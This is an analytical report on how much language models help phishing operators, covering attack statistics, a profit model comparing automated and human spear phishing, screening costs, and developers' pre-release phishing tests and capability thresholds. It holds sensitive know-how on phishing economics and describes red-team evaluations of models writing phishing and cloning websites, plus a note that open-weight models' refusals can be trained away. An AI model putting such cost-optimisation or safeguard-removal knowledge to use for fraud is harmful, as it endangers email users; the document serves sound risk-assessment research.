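According to Sublime Security's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, Microsoft detected a phishing campaign against American organisations in August 2025 that used image files containing malicious code. Microsoft's own AI assistant assessed the code as written by a language model, partly because it had long descriptive names and a needlessly elaborate structure. This evidence is again stylistic, and it concerns the code rather than the message that employees read.

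Case reports can't show how common such misuse is, because a developer sees only its own service, and only the misuse it recognises. An operator who asks for a polite payment reminder looks like any other customer, and the developer can't see one who runs an open-weight model. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found 89% more attacks by adversaries who used AI in 2025 than the year before. That count would rise if existing attackers took up AI, even if they attacked no more often or successfully.

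Some figures that seem to describe criminals may come from experiments. *SoK*, by Chen and colleagues, cites an industry report for click rates of up to 54% in AI-enabled phishing operations and about 12% in traditional campaigns. Heiding and colleagues measured the same rates among their volunteers. If the industry report took its figures from that experiment, they describe researchers' emails to people who were expecting marketing, not criminal campaigns.

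### Comparing scam checks with scams

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they used it to run them. This is encouraging, but the two kinds of use have very different consequences. Someone who checks a suspicious message usually protects one person, who was already suspicious and might not have fallen for it anyway, while an operator can send the text from a single conversation to thousands of people.

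Suppose that in one month a model is used for 3 million checks and scammers use it 1 million times. If one check in 100 prevents a loss, the checks prevent 30,000 losses. If every 20 uses by scammers cause one additional loss, those uses cause 50,000. The net effect is 20,000 more losses, even though there are three times as many checks as uses by scammers. If scammers caused one additional loss per 100 uses, the model would prevent 20,000 more losses than it caused.

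The ratio is also uncertain because scammers, unlike people checking a message, have a reason to hide what they're doing. It leaves out most of the work companies do to stop phishing, since a company's filter may examine millions of emails without anyone using ChatGPT.

### Phishing counts, breaches and losses

If models had made phishing much more effective, we might expect more attacks or more damage. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, publishes one of the longest-running counts of attacks. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* gives about 3.8 million attacks for 2025, almost the same as the 3.76 million of 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 the count was up 10.1%, and June's total of 425,808 was the highest for any month since April 2023. Attacks were therefore at least as frequent in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, as in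 June 2026, when models were far better.

An "attack" in these figures is a phishing website, not an email. Ten emails or a million can link to the same website, so the count could stay flat while operators sent many more messages. Problems with collecting reports can also change such counts. APWG's separate count of email campaigns fell by 45% as mail systems blocked the suspicious emails that users were trying to forward to APWG.

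The last quarter of 2025 is a useful test of whether attacks increased with AI use, because it includes the month when Hoxhunt's AI share jumped to 56%. APWG counted 4% fewer phishing websites than in the previous quarter, but 136% more attempts at business email compromise that asked for a wire transfer. Judging by the website count, operators seem to have changed how their emails looked without attacking more. A few busy groups could have caused the rise in wire-transfer attempts in a single quarter, with or without a language model.

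Phishing's measured share of attacks varies by source. ENISA attributes 60% of the intrusions in its 2025 report to phishing and 21% to exploited software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, reports that spear phishing by email fell from 41% to 31% of attempts to gain initial access, while voice phishing and other methods grew.

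The decline in email's share doesn't mean that these institutions received fewer spear phishing emails. If total attempts had doubled from 100 to 200, the number by email would have risen from 41 to 62. Operators may also have moved to phone calls because email filters had improved, or because AI had made calls easier. A study limited to email would miss any help AI gave with calls.

Loss figures are closest to what companies care about, but they depend on what victims notice and report. *SoK* cites more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models. The true total is probably far higher, since a victim rarely knows how an operator wrote an email. But models didn't cause all of the reported losses, because some of those victims would have lost the same money to an email written by hand.

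### Why trends don't identify uplift

Murray and colleagues' four quantities show why it is so hard to get from losses to uplift. If r is the share of losses that victims report, then

reported losses = r × actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

A rise in total reported losses doesn't show which factor changed. If victims report 24% of their losses instead of 20%, perhaps because an insurer now requires it, reported losses rise by a fifth without any additional crime.

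Even a real increase in crime may have causes other than language models. Between September 2025 and March 2026, KnowBe4 recorded a 139% increase in attacks that get past multi-factor authentication by placing a relay between the victim and the real login page. Operators can get the software for these attacks ready-made. If more stolen passwords now lead to usable accounts, losses will rise even if the emails are no more persuasive. Operators adopted these tools in the same years as language models, so researchers can't separate the two effects using a national total.

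Flat losses wouldn't show that models have no effect, either. Suppose models let operators carry out 30% more successful attacks, while better filters and login checks prevent 23% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Losses would stay about the same, since 1.30 × 0.77 is almost exactly 1, but they would have fallen by 23% if operators hadn't used models.

These statistics lack a comparison group of similar companies whose attackers had no access to language models. No such companies exist now, because anyone can download an open-weight model, but some attackers probably gained more than others. Before language models, few foreign operators could write convincing Finnish, while many could write passable English. If models help phishing operators, phishing losses should have grown faster among Finnish-speaking companies than among English-speaking ones.

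Suppose losses rose from 100 to 120 in the English-speaking group and from 10 to 20 in the Finnish-speaking group. If both would have grown at the same rate without the models' extra help in Finnish, Finnish losses would have reached only 12, so the extra help would account for the other 8. The estimate leaves out whatever help the models gave in both languages. It would be wrong if something else had changed only in Finland, such as how banks handle suspicious payments or how readily victims report losses.

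## What attacks and defence cost with and without language models

Loss statistics can't separate the effect of language models from everything else that changed in the same years. Another approach is to add up what an attack costs and earns with and without a model, and what a company pays to deal with it. Heiding and colleagues did this for the emails in their click experiment. In their central case, automated spear phishing earns about $98 an hour and a human expert earns $1.20. Most of that gap depends on their assumption about how long a person spends on each email.

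### What an hour of phishing earns

In their model, the operator's expected profit from one email is

profit per email = p × q × m − C − w × t

Here p is the click rate, q is the conversion rate, m is the payoff from a successful attack, C is the cost of producing and sending the message, t is the human working time in hours, and w is the hourly wage that the operator could earn in an ordinary job. (The paper's own cost formula subtracts C where it should add it, but its results match the version given here.) Dividing by t gives the profit per hour:

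profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

The central case uses a payoff of $136, a conversion rate of 2.35% and a global average wage of $2.25 an hour. Sending an email costs one cent, because a new domain name costs about $1 and filters tend to flag it after about 100 emails. Using language models adds four cents per automated email.

An automated email, with a click rate of 53.8%, brings in an average of 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72, which leaves $1.67 after the five-cent cost. At one minute of work per email, the operator sends 60 an hour and earns $100, which is $98 more than the ordinary wage. The expert's email brings in $1.73 and costs one cent to send, but takes 30 minutes. At two emails an hour, the expert earns $3.44, which is $1.20 more than the wage.

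The click rates are practically equal, so the gap in hourly profit comes from working time. If the expert also needed only one minute per email, the profit would be $101 an hour. If the automated emails took 30 minutes each, it would be $1.09 an hour.

Having a person check the automated emails reduced the profit to $39.70 an hour, because the checks took time and won almost no extra clicks. (The average time printed for this group, 4 minutes and 24 seconds per email, would give only about $21.)

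Heiding and colleagues put the advantage of automation at up to 50-fold for large campaigns. In the central case the ratio is about 80, but such ratios mean little when the smaller profit is close to zero. If the ordinary wage were $3.44 instead of $2.25, the expert's profit would disappear and the ratio would be infinite. At the American average wage of $34.55, the expert would earn $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job, while the operator with the automated tool would earn $66 more.

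Profit per email is a steadier measure. It is $1.63 for an automated email and $0.60 for an expert's, a ratio of 2.7. An operator with an endless supply of addresses should care about profit per hour, but one attacking the staff of a particular company will run out of addresses before time, and so should care about profit per email.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the automated tool costs another $16,120, for 260 hours of development at $62 an hour. At $1.63 per email, the operator recovers this after about 9,900 targets. The break-even point is about 2,800 targets at their highest conversion rate (7.9%) and about 46,000 at their lowest (0.6%).

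Even after recovering its development cost, automation may still have earned less than a human expert, who has no such cost. Each automated email earns about $1.04 more than an expert's, so automation earns more overall only after about 15,500 targets. Heiding and colleagues put this point at around 5,000, which doesn't follow from their published inputs. But they assume that the developer earns an American engineer's wage while the operator earns $2.25 an hour. If the developer also earned $2.25 an hour, development would cost $585, and the earnings from about 360 targets would recover it.

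### The assumptions about working time

The 30 minutes per expert email is close to the 34 minutes the researchers needed when they imitated their tool by hand, but they didn't send those handmade emails to the volunteers. The 54% click rate comes from the single email the experts wrote for their whole group of 24. The model therefore combines a labour estimate that fits the handmade emails with the click rate of the group email.

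If the experts spent half an hour on that one email, the work comes to 75 seconds per recipient and the profit to about $80 an hour, not far below the $98 for automation. Heiding and colleagues reasonably doubt that one text would work as well on a larger and more varied audience. If they are right, an operator would need a new text for each type of recipient, but not for each person.

The same problem affects the adapted spam. The model assumes 15 minutes of work for every recipient, so generic phishing appears to lose $0.80 an hour, but an operator writes a generic message only once. If those 15 minutes were spread over the 26 people in that group, generic phishing would earn about $35 an hour. Over 100 people, it would earn about $140, more than automated spear phishing. The 12% click rate is probably too high for ordinary recipients, but the example shows that generic phishing compares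 much better with automated spear phishing than the published figures suggest.

The one minute per automated email is also an assumption. The tool needs no human work for each email, and the minute is how long the researchers took to check an email that needed no changes. An operator who spent ten seconds on each would earn about $600 an hour. As the time approaches zero, the hourly profit grows without limit, and the supply of addresses and working domains becomes the real constraint.

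### The same model with emails from Braunschweig

The experiment by Czybik and colleagues provides a second set of inputs, with a faster human writer. Their researcher spent seven minutes on each tailored email, and 100 of these emails got 24 clicks. The 3,310 emails written by small open-weight models got 330 clicks. The table keeps the central case's payoff, conversion rate, message costs, wage and one minute of work per automated email.

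| | Volunteers: expert | Volunteers: automated | Braunschweig: researcher | Braunschweig: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per email sent | 54.2% | 53.8% | 24.0% | 10.0% |
| Work per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per email, including work | $1.14 | $0.09 | $0.27 | $0.09 |
| Cost per click | $2.10 | $0.16 | $1.14 | $0.88 |
| Profit per email | $0.60 | $1.63 | $0.49 | $0.23 |
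| Profit per hour | $1.20 | $98 | $4.20 | $13.90 |

With the inputs from Braunschweig, automation earns 3.3 times as much per hour as the researcher. This ratio is uncertain because the researcher's click rate is based on only 24 clicks. The ratio ranges from about 2 to 6 over the 95% confidence interval for that rate.

However, each of the researcher's emails earns more than twice as much as an automated one. The cost per click is nearly the same for both, whereas among the volunteers it was 13 times lower with automation.

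The threefold advantage still depends on the assumption that each email takes one minute. At ten seconds per email, an attacker using the models would earn about $94 an hour, 22 times as much as the researcher. With a model that matched the researcher's 24% click rate, an attacker spending one minute per email would earn about $41 an hour, roughly three times as much as with the models in the experiment. This calculation is one way to express a new model's marginal uplift in money, once someone has measured its click rate.

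Producing an email with a language model has cost little since the first experiments. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, estimated that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 spear phishing emails in under two hours for $10, or one cent each. The later tools cost more, at four cents per email for Heiding and colleagues and just under three cents for Czybik and colleagues, probably because they also search the web for each recipient, while Hazell started from the Wikipedia pages of British members of parliament.

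At these prices, the human labour that automation replaces matters more than the cost of using the models. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, wrote that automation cuts the cost of phishing by more than 95%. With the later inputs, the cost per email falls by 96% at the American wage and 92% at the global one. If the researcher in Braunschweig is the baseline, it falls by 68% at the global wage.

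Hazell argues that lower costs change whom operators attack. An operator who has to research each person by hand will pick the richest or most powerful targets, while one with a cheap tool can also send tailored emails to everyone else. The profit model can put numbers on this. An email is worth sending if the payoff is at least

m = (C + w × t) / (p × q)

With the volunteers' click rates, this minimum payoff falls from $89 for the expert to $7 for the automated tool, which would make many more people profitable to target. With the inputs from Braunschweig, it falls only from $48 to $37, because the automated emails are cheaper but work less often.

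### Conversion rates, payoffs and the work after the click

Nobody has good data on how often a click on a real phishing link makes money for the operator, so Heiding and colleagues borrowed conversion rates from online marketing. Their central rate is the median across industries, the lowest is 0.6%, for real estate, and the highest is 7.9%, for food and drink. The table shows the hourly profit at each rate.

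| Conversion rate | Volunteers: expert | Volunteers: automated | Braunschweig: researcher | Braunschweig: automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21 | −$0.70 | −$0.40 |
| 2.35% | $1.20 | $98 | $4.20 | $13.90 |
| 7.9% | $9.40 | $342 | $19.80 | $59 |

Automation does better in every row, as Heiding and colleagues point out for their own data. But whether phishing pays at all can depend on the conversion rate. With the Braunschweig click rates and the lowest conversion rate, both the researcher and an operator using the models would earn slightly more in an ordinary job at $2.25 an hour.

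Marketing is a doubtful guide to phishing conversion rates because buying something and typing in a password are very different decisions. In the lateral phishing experiment at the American university, 44% of the people who clicked entered data. If operators' victims did the same, a conversion rate of 2.35% would mean that about one in 19 of those who entered data made the operator money. That share could be far too high for a company with multi-factor authentication and far too low for one without it. The model also uses the same conversion rate for every method. If a tailored email attracts people who are only curious about a research project, fewer of them may give anything away.

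Heiding and colleagues took the payoff of $136 from a web page of phishing statistics and describe it as an average gain per successful attack. It was probably the average loss per phishing complaint to the FBI in 2021. The FBI's figures, reproduced by Warner (2022) in *BEC still 1 but investment fraud passes*, show losses of $44,213,707 from 323,972 phishing complaints, which is $136 per complaint. People can complain about a phishing email without having lost anything. If only one complaint in ten involved a loss, the average loss in those cases would be $1,360.

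The average loss per complaint was much higher in 2025, at about $1,120. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) reports FBI figures of 191,561 complaints and $215 million in losses. Part of the increase is because the 2025 figure includes spoofing, in which a criminal fakes a sender's identity. Including spoofing in the 2021 figure gives $369 per complaint, so the like-for-like increase is about threefold.

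Attacks on companies can bring in far more. IC3 (2026), the FBI's complaint centre for internet crime, counted 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025. The IC3 brochure gives the losses as $3 billion, or about $121,000 per complaint, which is 890 times the payoff in the model. A few very large thefts probably raise this average, and operators gain less than victims lose because banks recover some of the money and launderers take a share.

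A higher payoff makes it worth spending more time on each target. At $13,600 per success, with the Braunschweig click rates, the researcher's email would earn about $76 and the automated one about $32. Six extra minutes of work would bring in another $45, far more than the operator's time costs. Operators may therefore have the least reason to rely on a cheap automated email for the targets that matter most to companies, unless the model writes as well as a skilled person.

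The sums operators request may hint at whether they are moving to smaller targets. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*, the number of attempts to obtain a wire transfer rose by 57% between the second and third quarters of 2025, while the average amount requested fell by 42%, from $83,099 to $48,115. The total requested therefore fell by about 9%. We would expect many small attempts if attacks had become cheaper, but a few busy groups could again be responsible.

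Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high. An operator may have to test a stolen password, read the victim's mail and find somewhere to send the money. If that took five minutes per click, the hourly profit from automated emails to the volunteers would fall from $98 to $25. Models might shorten this work too, but nobody has measured by how much.

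Filters can have an even larger effect, because even cheap, automated phishing is profitable only if enough emails reach people. If every target had a filter that worked as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in tests, clicks might fall to about 1.5% of the emails sent. Each email would then bring in about five cents, the same as it costs to produce and send, and the operator would earn less than in an ordinary job.

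### What it costs to screen a company's email

Screening a message with a language model costs very little. Heiding and colleagues assume 287 tokens (word fragments) of input and about 300 of output per email, at 2025 prices. But a company pays to screen every message, and most are legitimate. If d is the cost of screening one message and b is the share of messages that are phishing, the company pays d / b for each phishing email screened.

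The table shows this cost for a company where 0.5% of mail is phishing. The last column assumes that an existing filter has already removed 97% of the phishing, so the model checks about 6,600 messages for each phishing email it receives.

| Model | Cost per 1,000 messages | Cost per phishing email met | The same, behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $3.36 | $0.67 | $22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $4.17 | $0.83 | $28 |
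| Claude Opus | $8.94 | $1.79 | $59 |

Even when no filter runs first, the company pays between 8 and 20 times as much to examine a phishing email as the operator pays to produce and send an automated one. Examining emails can still be worth the expense, because the loss the company is trying to avoid may be much larger than either cost.

Heiding and colleagues calculate how common phishing must be for screening to pay for itself. If a model detects a share D of phishing, this break-even share is

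b = d / (D × p × q × m)

At the lowest conversion rate, screening breaks even when phishing makes up 0.69% of email for GPT-5, 1.12% for Claude Opus and 2.56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Based on an estimate that about 1% of all email is phishing, the paper concludes that screening may already be worthwhile in some circumstances.

The published values follow from the formula only if people click on every phishing email. The break-even share for Claude Opus rises from 1.12% to 2.1% with the experiment's 54% click rate, and to 11% with the 10% click rate from Braunschweig. At the central conversion rate of 2.35%, the share is 0.5% with the 54% click rate and 2.9% with the 10% rate. The calculation also combines newer models' prices with older models' detection rates, so it may underestimate how much the newer models detect.

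The $136 is a more serious problem for a company, because a successful attack on a business can cost far more. Suppose that 10% of phishing emails draw a click, 2.35% of clicks lead to a loss, and Claude Opus detects 97% of phishing. Screening then pays for itself if a successful attack costs the company more than about $780 on average. If an existing filter has already caught 97% of the phishing, the break-even loss rises to about $26,000. That is well below the average loss in a complaint about business email compromise, but most phishing never leads to a fraud of that size. A company with a good filter could therefore reasonably screen only the messages its filter is unsure about, or those sent to people who can make payments.

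### What analysts' time costs

Screening costs more than the price of the model, because someone has to review the messages it flags. At a company that receives 100,000 messages, a 1% false positive rate produces 995 false alarms. If an analyst who costs $71 an hour spends two minutes on each, reviewing them costs about $2,360, compared with $336 to $894 for the model to screen all the messages.

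The hourly rate comes from Osterman Research's *The (Higher) Business Cost of Phishing* (2026), a September and October 2025 survey of 128 people in IT and security jobs at American organisations with 1,000 to 5,000 employees. IRONSCALES, which sells AI-based email security, commissioned it. The report updates Osterman Research's *The Business Cost of Phishing* (2022), which IRONSCALES also commissioned and which appeared a month before ChatGPT. The last row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

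| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits per hour | $68.26 | $71.15 | +4% |
| Time to deal with one phishing email | 27.5 minutes | 23.2 minutes | −16% |
| Cost per phishing email | $31.32 | $27.51 | −12% |
| Share of working time spent on phishing | 33.5% | 36.5% | +9% |
| Yearly cost of phishing work per person | $45,726 | $51,948 | +13.6% |
| Implied phishing emails per person per year | about 1,460 | about 1,890 | +29% |

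Osterman Research calculates the yearly cost by multiplying a person's pay by the share of time they spend on phishing, so the 13.6% increase combines a 4% rise in pay with a 9% rise in time. The survey leaves out losses from successful attacks.

The number of emails each person handles can be estimated by dividing the time they spend on phishing by the time per email. In a working year of 2,000 hours, 36.5% is 730 hours, enough for about 1,890 emails at 23.2 minutes each. The equivalent figures for 2022 were 670 hours and about 1,460 emails. Each person would be handling about 29% more phishing emails than three years earlier.

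If these figures are right, the total workload has grown even though each email takes less time. When the time per email falls by a share s, the total workload rises if the number of emails grows by more than s / (1 − s). For a 16% saving, that threshold is about 19%, so a 29% increase more than uses up the time saved.

A company can't rely on faster analysts alone. An operator who goes from 30 minutes per email to one minute can send 30 times as many in the same time. To keep their workload constant, analysts would have to cut their time per email by about 97%. A filter can examine 30 times as many emails without slowing down, so it matters a lot how many emails a company stops before a person has to look at them. Analysts can deal with many copies of the same email at once, but tailored emails make this harder.

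Osterman Research's *Business cost of phishing report*, a summary of the 2026 results, credits AI-powered defences with the faster handling and says that growth in attack volume overwhelmed the gains. The survey can't establish either claim, because it didn't compare organisations that use AI-based defences with those that don't, and its respondents couldn't know how many of the emails they handled came from operators using models.

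It didn't directly measure volume either. The 29% is based on the assumption that all the time people spend on phishing goes into handling individual emails, but some of it presumably goes into training staff, choosing products and writing reports. If that other work grew, the number of emails might have risen by less or not at all. People may also be handling more phishing emails even if operators haven't sent more, because detectors now find more of them, employees report more, or the security team has lost staff.

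The two surveys also drew respondents from different mixes of industries. In 2022, 39% of the 252 respondents worked in technology and another 8% in software, while in 2025 about 23% worked for IT or computer companies. Nearly all respondents in both years were managers or team leaders, who estimated their organisations' handling times from memory. Only 1.6% of the 2025 respondents were analysts in a security operations centre, so "cost per analyst" is a loose description of the $51,948.

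Chance could also account for some of the change of 3 percentage points between the surveys. Osterman Research doesn't publish the spread of the answers, but if the share of time spent on phishing had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points.

Outside counts of phishing don't show a similar rise, although they measure different things. APWG recorded 892,494 phishing websites in the third quarter of 2025, 30% fewer than the 1,270,883 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the same quarter of 2022. Complaints to the FBI about phishing and spoofing fell by 44% between 2021 and 2025. Operators may have sent more emails per website, and people may have become less likely to complain, so companies could still have received more phishing. But a 29% increase over three years is only about 9% a year, which hardly fits Osterman Research's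 description of growth as "in some cases, exponential".

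## What developers test before release and what their thresholds say about phishing

Researchers usually measure click rates and costs after a model is in use, but its developer has to judge the danger before release. Most of the largest developers have published capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have committed to add safeguards or withhold a model. Whether a model's phishing ability can put it over a threshold depends on what the developer tests and how it words the threshold.

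The phishing tests with published details mostly measure what a model can do, and provide little evidence of how much it adds to what an operator could do without it. Most thresholds concern large cyberattacks, in which phishing may be one step. Meta is the main exception, because its current framework also covers large-scale fraud.

### A conversation with a simulated victim

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the security tests that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models. In the phishing test, a language model generates a profile of a fictional victim, with an occupation, interests, a location and a cultural background, and a model then plays that person. The model under test writes to the victim over several turns, trying to build rapport and get the victim to do something unsafe, such as installing malicious software or revealing confidential details about an employer.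 A model also scores the finished conversation.

To check the automated scoring, four people rated five models on the same ten cases without knowing which model had written what. The scale ran from 1 (repetitive and unconvincing) to 5 (highly convincing). GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B (the largest Llama model) 2.62, and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The automated judge scored 250 conversations per model. In its ranking, GPT-4 Turbo came first, with Qwen 2 72B close behind, followed by two Llama models and then Mixtral.

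Wan and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 could help operators scale up moderately convincing spear phishing, but is unlikely to be more dangerous than models already available. The judge's scores support this claim about marginal uplift. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, so the most relevant comparison is with another one, and Qwen 2, which anyone could already download, scored higher. The test even favoured Llama 3, because Meta used versions that weren't trained to refuse harmful requests, while the other companies' models presumably were.

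The scores don't show how much any of these models would help an operator. The test includes no human writer and no ordinary phishing text, so we don't know what a typical criminal would score. In the experiment at the American university, emails by GPT-4, a close relative of the model that averaged 2.90, drew about as many clicks as a communications professional's. A model with an "intermediate" score may therefore do as well as a professional, although that experiment used single emails.

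The automated scores correlated strongly with the human ones (r = 0.89). The 95% confidence interval is about 0.81 to 0.94 if the correlation compares 50 individual conversations, but 0.04 to 0.99 if it compares only the five models' averages, which would rule out very little. In either case, the raters judged how persuasive a conversation looked without being the targets of the persuasion.

A bigger problem is that a model playing the victim may not behave like a real person, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge. Litvak found that changing an email agent's standing instructions could greatly change how much phishing it let through, and a simulated victim might be just as sensitive to its instructions. The test is therefore more useful for ranking models that all face the same simulated victim than for predicting how many people they would fool. It is also cheap and quick to repeat, and it covers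 the replies that follow a first message, which the click experiments leave out.

Another test in the same paper does measure uplift, but in hacking. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and saved about nine minutes per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant.

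All participants worked without the model first, so practice may have made the model look more helpful than it was. Giving half of them the model first would have balanced out this effect. Some participants were also short of time in the second hour, which would have made the model look less helpful. Results varied so much between people that the study could detect only large effects, as Wan and colleagues point out, so a modest benefit to novices remains possible.

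### Which stages of an attack a model makes cheaper

Google DeepMind's framework estimates how much a model reduces the time, money and skill an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues first choose seven representative types of attack, including phishing. For each type, they identify bottlenecks, the stages that demand a lot of these resources, and test whether a model can do the work at those stages. They then combine the results into an estimate for the whole attack.

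In its simplest form, that last step is a weighted sum. If stage i accounts for a share sᵢ of the cost of an attack, and a model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction rᵢ, the total cost falls by

Σ sᵢ × rᵢ

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the shares by working out what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack, without AI. Reconnaissance averaged 19% of the cost, preparing the malicious material 36%, and delivery 8%. A model that halved the cost of reconnaissance would make such an attack about 10% cheaper.

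The same model would be more helpful to someone who only wants to send spear phishing emails. The researcher in Braunschweig spent five of the seven minutes per email on research, so halving the research time would cut the work by 36%. Rodriguez and colleagues picked the thirteen attacks for their exceptional impact, and none was an ordinary payment fraud, so the cost shares of those attacks are probably a poor guide to most phishing.

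For phishing, the framework lists three bottlenecks: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the target. Rodriguez and colleagues expect AI to help with research and to make messages more convincing and personal, but they didn't test this. Their 50 tests are hacking challenges in which a model must find and exploit software flaws, avoid detection or move through a simulated network. None of the types they describe involves persuading a person.

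Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at developing malicious software, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. They judged that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That is reasonable for hacking with this early 2025 model, but the tests provide almost no evidence about the quality of its emails.

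The published results are also success rates, not savings in hours or money. A measure of savings for phishing would be closer to the cost per click in the profit model, where automation saved far more among the volunteers than in Braunschweig. Anyone basing a framework on costs would therefore need to specify which kind of human work is the baseline.

### Copies of websites

An operator who wants passwords needs a convincing web page as well as an email. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) had 40 models each try five times to copy an existing website. They counted an attempt as successful if the code ran without errors and displayed a page.

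Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded every time, while the five Llama models never did. Among the sites that worked, those from the GPT-5 family looked most like the original. The researchers compared the images pixel by pixel and rescaled the results from 0% for the least similar copy to 100% for the closest, so even a copy that scored 100% may have looked wrong to a person.

A failure could mean that a model couldn't build the site or that it refused to. According to the results, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused, but according to the description of the methods, no model did. The Llama models seem to have had trouble using the programming tools. The difference matters for a release decision because a refusal protects people only as long as operators can't get around it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

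Malloy and Tegawende didn't show the copies to potential victims or compare them with the phishing kits that operators can already get. A model that builds a working copy in a few minutes may not help an operator much if they already have one of these kits.

### Which tests have a comparison group

| Test | What the results are compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, simulated phishing | Other models | Relative ability to persuade a simulated victim |
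| Wan and colleagues, hacking with an assistant | The same people without the model | Uplift in hacking |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, hacking challenges | Difficulty levels set by experts | Ability at some stages of an attack |
| Malloy and Tegawende, website copies | Other models and the original site | Ability and willingness to build a copy |

Only the hacking study compares people with and without a model. Such studies, called uplift studies, seem rare in cybersecurity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists more than 40 public documents on tests of models' offensive abilities, including developers' own reports. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only two entries on its list include an uplift study, and both describe the tests of Llama 3. The list is incomplete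 and ends in 2025, so it doesn't show how developers tested the models they released in 2026.

The Forum includes social engineering among the areas that developers can test, and mentions phishing simulations as a method. However, the five tasks it names as evidence that a model may have crossed a threshold don't include writing a message that fools someone. They are planning an attack, finding unknown software flaws, developing complex malicious software, gaining further access inside a system, and attacking a well-defended target without human help. Planning includes collecting information on targets, which phishing operators also do.

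### Fraud and phishing in Meta's thresholds

Meta's earlier framework already had a threshold for fraud. The third of its three catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity was widespread economic damage through "scaled long form fraud and scams" (Meta, 2025). In long-form scams, criminals build trust over time before taking a victim's money. The framework didn't name phishing in that scenario.

The highest threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome, meaning that it wouldn't happen without that model. Phishing could hardly meet this test, since people have phished without language models since the 1990s. A model could still reach the second-highest level by giving significant uplift, and Meta would then not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

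Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, mentions phishing twice.

| | Earlier framework (February 2025) | Current framework (version 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud outcome | Widespread economic damage to individuals or companies | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Scams named as examples | Long-form investment scams | The same, plus phishing, baiting and impersonation |
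| Spear phishing as part of a cyberattack | Not named | Named as an ability that could enable a major attack |
| Cost baseline for fraud | Services on the black market | What is feasible without frontier AI |
| Test for the "high" level | Significant uplift | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario |

The new baseline may matter more than the new examples. The earlier framework defined an uplift study as one whose control group could use existing AI models, so it measured marginal uplift. The current framework compares fraud with what would be possible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", which is closer to plain uplift. Suppose a new model could produce and send tailored emails for 8 cents each, including labor. That would save only a cent per email compared with the automated emails sent to the volunteers, so the model would look harmless under the earlier framework. Under the current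 one it would look important, because it would save more than a dollar per email compared with the experts' emails.

The second baseline avoids the problem of many small increases that each look unimportant, but it also means a model could reach the threshold even if withholding it would change little. The phrase leaves some doubt about whether the baseline includes older models. Elsewhere in the framework, though, Meta says that an outcome must be impossible at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI.

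Phishing could count towards Meta's "high" level in two ways. As part of a major cyberattack, it matters only after a model has done well at hacking. Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges. If the model stays below 75% in every category, its rating for this kind of attack is "moderate or lower", however good its phishing emails are. The 75% is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so if every attempt had the same chance p, the model would reach it when

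1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.75

which gives p ≈ 13%. A model that passes this point faces harder tests, one of which is whether it can automate any step that Meta considers a bottleneck for attackers. Spear phishing could be such a step.

Phishing could count under the fraud outcome even without any hacking ability. Meta's experts identify the main obstacles for fraudsters, then design a test and set a threshold for each obstacle that AI might remove. The framework's two examples of abilities that would matter are moving stolen money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of fake accounts, neither of which involves writing messages. Leaving out writing makes sense if text no longer limits fraudsters, which may be the case since automated emails cost a few cents each.

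Meta describes the phishing ability that would concern it as producing highly targeted messages "at massive scale with a high success rate", but gives no numbers. A high success rate could mean the 54% of volunteers who clicked, the 10% in Braunschweig, or some share of recipients who lose money, so two careful evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

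### Phishing in other developers' thresholds

The Forum's report compares its members' thresholds for cyberattacks as they stood in January 2026. The table paraphrases four of them.

| Developer and level | Ability that reaches the threshold | Where phishing could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new software flaws, beyond what public tools allow | Nowhere |
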